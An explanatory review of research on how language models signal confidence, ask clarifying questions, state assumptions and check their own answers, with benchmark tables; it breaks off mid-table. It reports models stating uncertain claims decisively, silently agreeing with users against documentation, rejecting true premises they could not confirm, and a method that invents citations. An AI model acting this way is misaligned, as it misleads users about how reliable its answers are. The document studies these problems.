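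A model can abstain selectively on questions it is more likely to get wrong, even without a stated threshold for abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence from its internal probabilities and found that it closely tracked the model's error rate. The same measure predicted when GPT-4o would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors.

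### Training and prompting for honest confidence

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used this reward:

**reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²**

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the new reward, a right answer stated with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, ordinary training gives the model 0.3 points on average whatever confidence it states, because only correctness is rewarded. Under the new reward, stating 0.9 confidence in that answer scores −0.27 on average, and stating 0.3 scores 0.09.

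A model that gives an answer with a chance *p* of being right, and rates it honestly, earns *p*² on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and rates it at 0, it earns nothing. The best strategy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and rate it honestly. Some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honestly rated answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and rate it at 0.

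The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six datasets not used in training.

| Model | Wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, HotpotQA | 60.3% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
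| Ordinary training, HotpotQA | 37.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward, HotpotQA | 37.9% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Before training, unfamiliar datasets | 46.7% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training, unfamiliar datasets | 46.1% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward, unfamiliar datasets | 43.8% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The task had no option to abstain, so fewer answers can't explain any of these differences. On HotpotQA, the calibration reward left the error rate about the same as ordinary training did, but it made the confidence scores more useful. After ordinary training, the scores didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones at all, while the calibration reward's AUC of 0.69 gives a user some guidance on what to check. On the unfamiliar datasets, ordinary training made calibration worse than before, and the new reward roughly halved the original calibration error. But an average gap of 21 points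 is still large, and a 7-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A separate model trained to predict which answers were right came close on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.66, but its AUC fell to 0.58 on the unfamiliar datasets. This approach also requires developers to train and run a second large model.

Most people read sentences rather than confidence scores, so Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether models' wording matches their uncertainty. They measured confidence by sampling 20 further responses to each question and checking how consistently these supported each claim in the original answer. A separate judge model rated how decisively each claim was worded. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. If a model flatly states a date that only 30% of its other responses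 support, decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.3 and faithfulness is 0.3. If it writes "possibly" and the judge rates that at 0.4, faithfulness rises to 0.9.

The researchers tested 16 models on ten datasets and averaged the scores, giving each level of confidence equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With no special instruction, the models scored close to 0.5 or lower, and they often wrote decisively even when their answers varied widely. Simply asking them to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the exact wording of the request made little consistent difference. With the best request for each dataset, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.41 to 0.61 and GPT-4o mini from 0.45 to 0.52.

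MetaFaith is a set of longer prompts that tell the model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time. The prompts require no training or access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user could try them.

But a faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model repeats the same invented date in all 20 responses, stating that date confidently earns a perfect faithfulness score. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate links between faithfulness and ordinary calibration. Two established calibration methods sharply reduced faithfulness, and one of them cut GPT-4o mini's score on a set of factual questions from 0.57 to 0.13.

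### Fewer errors or fewer answers

OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison can be used to estimate roughly how much of a fall in errors comes from answering fewer questions. o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong, but answered only 48%. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it also answered 48%, it would have got about 36% of all questions wrong and 12% right. Answering fewer questions could therefore account for about 39 points of the 49-point fall in errors.

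Abstaining more often does not by itself explain the other 10 points. The newer model also got 22% of the questions right, nearly twice what random withholding would have left. Since the older model got only 24% right while answering almost everything, the newer one probably gained more from choosing which questions to answer than from knowing more. Under a confidence target of 0.5, which deducts one point per error, the newer model would still score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

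Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* applies the same scoring to current models. The first version has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original evaluation with 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, when only four of 40 models were above zero. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 33, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

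Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published scores and rates are enough to estimate roughly how often some models answered.

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
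|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, first version | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

(Rounding means that the last row adds up to 101%.)

Artificial Analysis also publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including abstentions. On v1.1, Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, although only 24% of its full answers were wrong. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer.

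A model can therefore get a low rate by answering very few questions. In September, the lowest rate on the first version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model whose accuracy was far below the top. OpenAI has pointed out that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. On v1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its main score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have given partial answers or none to about half of them. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

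Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is harder to explain by abstention alone. If Fable 5.1 had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as Carbon, it would have got about 48% of questions right and 15% wrong. Carbon got 59% right and 5% wrong. Compared with Fable's actual results, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

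The difference grows with the penalty for errors. Under a confidence target of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 per 100 questions and Fable only about 2. Fable might decline more questions if its instructions stated that penalty, which could be tested with explicit thresholds.

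## Experiments on stated assumptions and clarifying questions

An accurate answer can still be wrong for the user if it answers a different question from the one they meant. Someone in Toronto who asks for the top rate of income tax might get the correct figure for the United States. Checking a source would expose an invented rate but confirm this one, and a well-calibrated model could reasonably state 95% confidence in it. The error is the assumption about the country, which the user has no reason to suspect if the answer doesn't mention the country.

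Some hidden assumptions are in the user's question. If someone asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, answering "1921" accepts a false premise, since he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. Other questions leave out a detail that only the user can supply, such as the destination of a parcel they want to post. A model can also choose between reasonable options without saying so. Asked for "our best shop last year", it might rank the shops by revenue when the owner cares about profit. The last two cases overlap, because a model that doesn't ask about a missing detail has to guess it. A model should correct a false premise, but it can handle a missing detail by either asking about it or stating what it assumed.

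### False premises

In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues planted invented details in simulated clinical cases. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "black blood cells" and "renal stormblood rebound echo" as examples. Chatbots often accepted the inventions and described them in detail. According to Medical Economics (2025), error rates reached 83% without safeguards. Cautionary prompts reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

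Invented terms make errors easy to score, because any explanation of a condition that doesn't exist must be wrong. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) also used invented terms in 45 of the 100 orthodontics questions in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. But a review of medical tests, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classes the Omar study as unlike real-world use because the study misrepresented facts on purpose. The 83% figure therefore shows how readily a model can accept a planted falsehood, but not how often doctors would run into the problem.

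A test in which every question contains a falsehood also can't show whether a warning makes the model worse at ordinary questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, used four sets of questions that included both true and false premises. They compared direct answering with several remedies, from an instruction to look for false premises to procedures that list and fact-check each premise. A judge model scored the responses from 1 to 5, where a 5 meant that the response clearly corrected a false premise or, on an ordinary question, didn't try to correct anything. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on ordinary questions.

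The researchers read 100 real questions from users of AI models and found a false premise in about 13. At that rate, a method that gains one point on questions with false premises must lose less than about 0.15 points on other questions to improve the overall score. Direct answering had a better overall score than any of the remedies.

The fact-checking step caused most of the problems, because the models tended to reject any premise they couldn't confirm. Gemini 3 Flash with web search did comparatively well on a set of questions built from a public database, rejecting 94% of the false premises and accepting 76% of the true ones. If it checked one premise in each of 1,000 questions, and 130 of those premises were false, it would reject 122 of the false premises and 206 of the true ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of true premises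 when using web search.

Those results don't rule out using a cautionary prompt in a hospital. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may be more common when lay people ask about medicine or law. Their overall score also gives equal weight to needless corrections and reinforced falsehoods, and that weighting is doubtful when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

Coding agents can often check a user's claim against the project's own files. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on tasks in which the user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never silently went along with the user in six replies each. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along every time, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only three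 of six replies when run in Google's own coding tool. Six replies are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that the agent software can matter as well as the model.

### Missing details

The value of asking clarifying questions is easiest to measure in coding, where tests show whether the result works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write vague summaries of 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents. Agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to ask questions. In the last setting, GPT-4o also played the user and could answer only from the full report and the names of the files to change.

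All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask clarifying questions. The largest relative gain was 74%, such as going from 20 problems solved in 100 to about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own success rate with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Getting the information was not always enough to solve a problem. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%.

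The prompt told the agents that the user was holding back useful details and required them to ask. The gains therefore show how much the answers helped, but not whether an agent would have known to ask for them. Real users may also be less patient and less well informed than the simulated user, which had the full report.

A second experiment gave agents either a full report or a summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. The prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged asking.

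| Model and encouragement | Vague reports where it failed to ask | Full reports where it asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. When most requests are clear, even a moderate rate of needless questions produces many of them. If 20 of 100 tasks were vague, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would ask about roughly 18 of them and roughly 19 of the 80 clear ones, so more than half of its questions would be unnecessary.

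These models are old, but more recent agents also tend to proceed without asking. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Users pushed back or interrupted in about half of turns.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied the effect of missing details in questions given to deep research agents, which search for sources and write long, cited reports. They collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rewritten a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final version added information, most often a limit on scope such as a time period or population. The team then removed similar details from benchmark questions and scored the answers against the original questions.

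In one example, the full question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When the researchers removed every kind of detail they could from one set of questions, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since no agent can reliably guess what a user has left out. An agent that stopped to ask presumably scored badly too, because nobody was there to reply.

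Checking every citation would have done little to show a user that the reports on vague questions were much less useful. On the two benchmarks where the researchers could check citations, 71% of the documents GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims when the question was complete and 69% did when it was vague, a difference that could easily be chance.

The agents rarely acknowledged the gap. On the vaguest versions of the same questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 18% of the time, stated an assumption 8% of the time, and otherwise answered as if nothing were missing. Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller model trained for research, did not acknowledge the gap in 93% of its answers.

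*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that models' earlier assumptions could continue to affect their work after the user had clarified the request. In a supplementary test, telling the model to discard those assumptions and restart from the clarified request raised success by 10 percentage points, to 27.5%. The paper doesn't present this instruction as a general solution, but it suggests that asking before the work begins is safer than correcting a guess later.

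### Silent choices and the instruction to state assumptions

Models don't usually state their assumptions unprompted, even when the result depends on them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined this in code that predicts risk. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to know which children would come to harm if nobody intervened. The researchers told the models to train a predictor only on cases without an intervention. This works only under certain assumptions, including that the records capture the important differences between those cases and the others. If social workers stepped in because of warning signs they never wrote down, the remaining cases will look misleadingly safe.

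Among responses that followed the procedure correctly, only 2.4% of those from the initial set of models named at least one key assumption, compared with 21.1% of those from a later set of frontier models. On the child-welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while the other frontier models did so in 25 of 120. An agency using most of these models would have received code that did what it asked, with no warning about when the predictions would be unreliable.

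Developers could have models state their assumptions as part of the output. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model list its assumptions about matters such as data formats, error handling and security while writing the code. For example, a user might learn from the list that the program overwrites any existing file with the same name, and could change that behavior before losing data.

It is much less clear whether the plain instruction "state your assumptions" reduces errors. Nobody appears to have run a clean test, which would give the same model the same tasks with and without that instruction, then measure how many answers were wrong and how many of the wrong ones users caught.

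*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) is the closest test of the model's side. Mehta ran coding agents five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but on 19 tasks all five fixes failed. Failed fixes for the same task tended to be similar, which suggests that the agent kept misreading the problem in the same way. Mehta then told agents to state their understanding of the bug and their plan for fixing it before editing any code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

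In a batch of 250 runs, those changes amount to one fewer success for Claude and four more for GPT-5. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that a model will notice its misreading once it has to write it down. There may also have been few misreadings to catch, because SWE-bench Verified leaves out bug reports that human reviewers considered too vague. Above all, no user read the statements. A developer who saw "I take this to be a display problem" might have corrected the agent at once.

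*Clarification Is Not Correction* reports that listing assumptions helped, although models could still go ahead while uncertain. Among the research agents, Wen and colleagues found that, for three of the four types of vague question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions did harm, because the agents chose when to do it and may have done so mostly when a question was especially hard to interpret. The scores also didn't account for the chance that a user might notice a wrong assumption and ask again.

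### How clarifying questions affect users

A clarifying question involves the user before the answer arrives, but it can also make the answer seem more reliable than it is. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. A brief listed the requirements the assistant's answer had to meet. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

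Each participant received one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, an answer might suit someone who wanted to install the lock but recommend a model that took two weeks to arrive, when the brief required installation within one week. The researchers assembled all the answers from prepared paragraphs, so both groups saw the same number of errors.

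| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong answers whose error the participant named | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant, but the other three were. Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They accepted 60% of wrong answers when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. Someone who sees that the assistant respected their wish to install the lock may consider installation settled and overlook the delivery date.

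The higher acceptance of correct answers is partly a benefit. Participants who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on personal preference, presumably because the answers they received already suited them. Because those answers were tailored, the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of being asked questions. The experiment also used a relatively visible kind of mistake. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error.

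The study held the number of errors constant, but a good question should reduce it. In the formula for surviving errors, *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), questions can lower both *e* and *c*. If acceptance of wrong answers rises from 39% to 52%, the questions must prevent at least a quarter of the errors to leave the user no worse off. If an error counts as caught only when it is named, the share that survives rises from 62% to 70%, and the questions need to prevent only about 11%. Clarifying questions could easily prevent enough errors when the main risk is a missing detail, but they are less likely to when the main risk is a mistake unrelated to the questions.

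### What asking and disclosing cost

Clarifying questions take time, and some yield little useful information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task when the prompt required them, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but gained only slightly more information. Claude looked through the code first and asked about what it couldn't find. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user couldn't supply. Asking didn't shorten the work either, as Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from 65 steps to 75.

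The value of a clarifying question depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a question takes the user 30 seconds to answer and a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, asking saves time on average when the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The threshold should be much lower before an agent deletes files or sends a payment, and higher for a quick draft the user can easily revise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude reflects the same trade-off when it discourages too many clarifying questions in simple tasks.

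Stating an assumption lets an agent keep working without waiting for a reply, which is attractive for overnight runs if the user can undo the result in the morning. But the user then has to read the assumptions. If every answer came with 12 assumptions that took five seconds each to read, the user would spend a minute on each list. If only one list in 20 contained an assumption worth correcting, each useful correction would take 20 minutes of reading, and many people would stop long before then. Users are more likely to read a short list of assumptions that could change the answer. In the income tax example, that list would include "I assumed you meant the United States" but not "I assumed you wanted a percentage."

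## Experiments on self-checks and outside checks by models

Confidence scores and lists of assumptions leave the checking to the user. Developers would often prefer the model to find its own mistakes before anyone reads the answer, which would lower *e* in the formula for surviving errors. In a self-check, the model rereads its answer and looks for faults without new information. An outside check uses something the model did not write, such as a web page, a test result or a person's judgement. This matters because a model that has learned a false date can easily repeat it in a self-check.

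### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a self-check that later researchers have often tested or extended. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
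3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It revises the draft. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

Models tend to repeat what is already in the prompt, so if the draft is still there at step 3, the model may copy the mistake it is supposed to be checking. The stricter versions therefore answer the questions without the draft, and one of them puts each question in a separate prompt. The form of the question also matters, because ChatGPT tended to agree with claims posed as yes/no questions, whether or not they were true.

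The method works because models can do better on a narrow question than on a broad one. When Llama 65B, the main model tested, wrote lists of names, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The table shows the best version of the method for each of two tasks. The biography counts are estimates from the published averages.

| Llama 65B | Right items per answer | Wrong items per answer | Share right |
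|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people, no check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Lists of people, with check | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Biographies, no check | 9.3 | 7.3 | 56% |
| Biographies, with check | 8.8 | 3.5 | 71% |

Much of this improvement comes from deletion. The check removed 77% of the wrong names but also more than a third of the right ones, and most of the remaining names were still wrong. It did much better on biographies, removing on average about half a correct fact and nearly four false ones from each. Deletion can't explain all of the improvement, because on questions with several short answers, the check increased both the share of answers that were right and the share of right answers that the model found.

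The best biography version also compares each checking answer with the draft in a separate prompt. With ten questions, that takes at least 23 calls to the model instead of one. Separate prompts don't help if the model's knowledge is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without external data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect answers.

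*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) extends self-verification to citations with a method called VeriFact-CoT. The model drafts an answer, picks out its factual claims and writes a query for each. It then simulates the fact-check from memory, produces a plausible source for each claim and includes these sources in the final answer. In the paper's example, the model cites *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for the date of a Spanish king's death without consulting it.

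García and colleagues call their experimental results "fabricated", so the gains they report are not evidence that the method works. The design is also a bad idea for limiting confident errors, because a made-up citation looks like evidence that readers can check and suggests that somebody consulted the source.

### The dispute over self-correction

A month after the Chain-of-Verification paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-checks often made answers worse. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, so each review took two more model calls.

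| Share of answers right | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On a sample of 200 maths problems, GPT-4 made 9 errors before review and 22 after two reviews. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer in maths, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct an error. The drop in accuracy depended on the wording of the review prompt. With a gentler prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell only to 58.0% after one review, but to 41.5% after two.

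Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests because their systems used the answer key to stop once an answer was right, so the model couldn't change it to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in a study of constrained writing, where the review prompt gave clearer instructions than the first prompt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

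These results are compatible with those for Chain-of-Verification. A model can improve a list by deleting a doubtful name, but to fix a wrong sum it has to find the right one. Huang and colleagues also let the model see its first answer during the review, which the stricter versions of Chain-of-Verification avoid.

Whether a check helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If *e* is the share of first answers that are wrong, *f* is the share of those that the check fixes, and *s* is the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

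**new error rate = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × s**

The check reduces errors only when the model's error rate, *e*, is greater than *s*/(*f* + *s*). Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured *f* and *s* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. Chain-of-Verification fixed 40.8% of wrong answers (*f*) and spoiled 7.5% of right ones (*s*), which puts the break-even error rate at about 15.5%. At those rates, a model that got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong would end up with about 230 errors, while a model that got only 50 wrong would end up with about 101. The rates surely vary with the difficulty of the questions, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a check can fix a much larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones and still add errors when the model is already accurate.

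Results from materials science fit this pattern. In *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction by five models that answer without an extended reasoning stage worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

### Self-checks by newer models

More recent experiments have produced more favorable results for self-checks, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning questions, expert-level questions and word games. Solving each logic puzzle required finding a set of true/false values that satisfied a long list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

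| Model and task | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, open-ended reasoning | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
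| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

(The last two columns are shares of all questions.)

Across the five models, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on the logic puzzles and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Within the reasoning test, the gains also tended to be larger on subtasks whose answers two AI judges rated easier to check.

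Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the expert questions rose slightly after the review, but the gain was not statistically significant. The review fixed 16% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones, so accuracy rose only because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. The model may have been switching between guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something similar in a word-association game, where it changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse.

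Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with other ways of using the same number of calls, such as taking a majority vote. It is also unclear from their figures whether reasoning models benefit. These models may already correct themselves before they give a first answer, which would leave fewer errors for a second pass to find. Tie and colleagues found almost no gain for DeepSeek-V3 on most tests, but larger gains for QwQ-32B. They class both as reasoning models, although DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary chat model whose training drew on a reasoning model.

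Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports a 2026 finding by Li that weaker models corrected a higher share of their own errors than stronger ones did. Results from Stav and colleagues only partly support this. On open-ended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed about 9% of its wrong answers, compared with 14–24% for the four weaker models. On the multiple-choice version, it fixed 25%, a higher share than three of the four weaker models did.

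Some evidence suggests that models can spot mistakes in a chain of reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the reasoning of open models, which often corrected them. But a planted error is probably easier to catch than a natural one, because the model might never have made it, and a model's own mistakes come from the same knowledge it uses to check them.

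### Checks that bring in new information

The answer key in the experiments by Huang and colleagues is a perfect outside check, and using it cut GPT-3.5's errors in school maths from 24.1% to 15.7% without making any right answers wrong. Nobody has an answer key in ordinary work, but a good set of software tests is a partial substitute because its results can also determine whether the model stops or tries again.

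Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion, in which the model reviews a failed attempt and tries again, with and without outside tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two paragraphs, the average error rate was 19% with no check, 30% with Reflexion but no tools, and 12% with Reflexion and tools. Reflexion's designers built it to use tools, so removing them was a severe test. Another self-check, Self-Refine, reduced the error rate to 14.5%, about the same as RARR, which searches for evidence and revises the draft to match. RARR's advantage was clearer in the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it fixed 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones. At those rates, RARR fixes more answers than it spoils when the initial error rate is above about 9%, compared with 15.5% for Chain-of-Verification.

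The study's largest gains, on the science test GPQA, are the least convincing because the unchecked models averaged only 18.6%. Guessing would have scored 25% if the researchers used the test's usual four-option format, so the first prompt may have lowered the models' scores. Huang and colleagues had criticised earlier work for using weak first prompts.

The researchers also measured costs on 150 competition maths problems.

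| Check | New information | Calls | Tokens | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.0 | 791 | 31.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | 1.0 | 2,019 | 25.0% |
| Reflexion without tools | No | 3.5 | 1,460 | 27.2% |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | 4.0 | 1,712 | 25.5% |
| RARR | Yes | 2.0 | 533 | 23.7% |
| RATT, a more elaborate search method | Yes | 3.0 | 2,185 | 21.3% |

With so few problems, a two-point gap is a difference of only three answers, so the ranking of the methods isn't reliable. Chain-of-Verification used a single call here, which suggests the model still had the draft in its context when it answered its checking questions.

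A check can also run while the model is writing. *Language hooks* (de Mijolla, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses small programs to inspect the text after every sentence, much as the hooks in Claude Code inspect an agent's actions. Each hook has a trigger, a program and a rule that stops it from running endlessly. When the calculator hook runs, a second model extracts the calculations from the latest sentence and a maths program repeats them. If one is wrong, the hook corrects it and deletes the reasoning that follows, so the mistake can't spread. The retrieval hook writes five search queries and rewrites the sentence if it can cite one of the results.

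The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from each of four sets.

| Question set | Wrong without hooks | Wrong with hooks |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| School maths with very large numbers | 55.8% | 47.8% |
| HotpotQA | 72.0% | 61.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar fact test | 71.2% | 53.0% |

The calculator hook made almost no difference on easy sums because the model could already do them. On the fact questions, the error rates are a little misleading because they count refusals as wrong answers. A third hook prompted the model to make its best guess when it declined to answer for lack of information, so some of the improvement comes from answering more questions. Retrieval also helped. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that the model had first declined, its guesses scored 26.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer without retrieval and 52.2 with it. Without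 retrieval, a user would usually be better off with a refusal than a guess.

Each use of the retrieval hook adds at least two model calls and five searches, on top of the trigger that runs after every sentence. This could make long answers much slower.

De Mijolla and colleagues also tested PAL, a method in which the model writes a short program and a computer runs it to get the answer. On the problems with large numbers, PAL cut the error rate from 55.8% to 44.2%. On the ordinary problems, it made slightly more errors than the unaided model, 21.2% against 20.2%. Running the program prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't correct a program that multiplies 12 by 7 when the problem called for adding them.

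### Why a second AI is weaker evidence than it looks

Another model is a convenient outside check, but its agreement is less informative when the two models share errors. Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions and each gets 200 wrong. The table compares independent errors with a case where the second assistant repeats 120 of the first one's errors.

| Hypothetical result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
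|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
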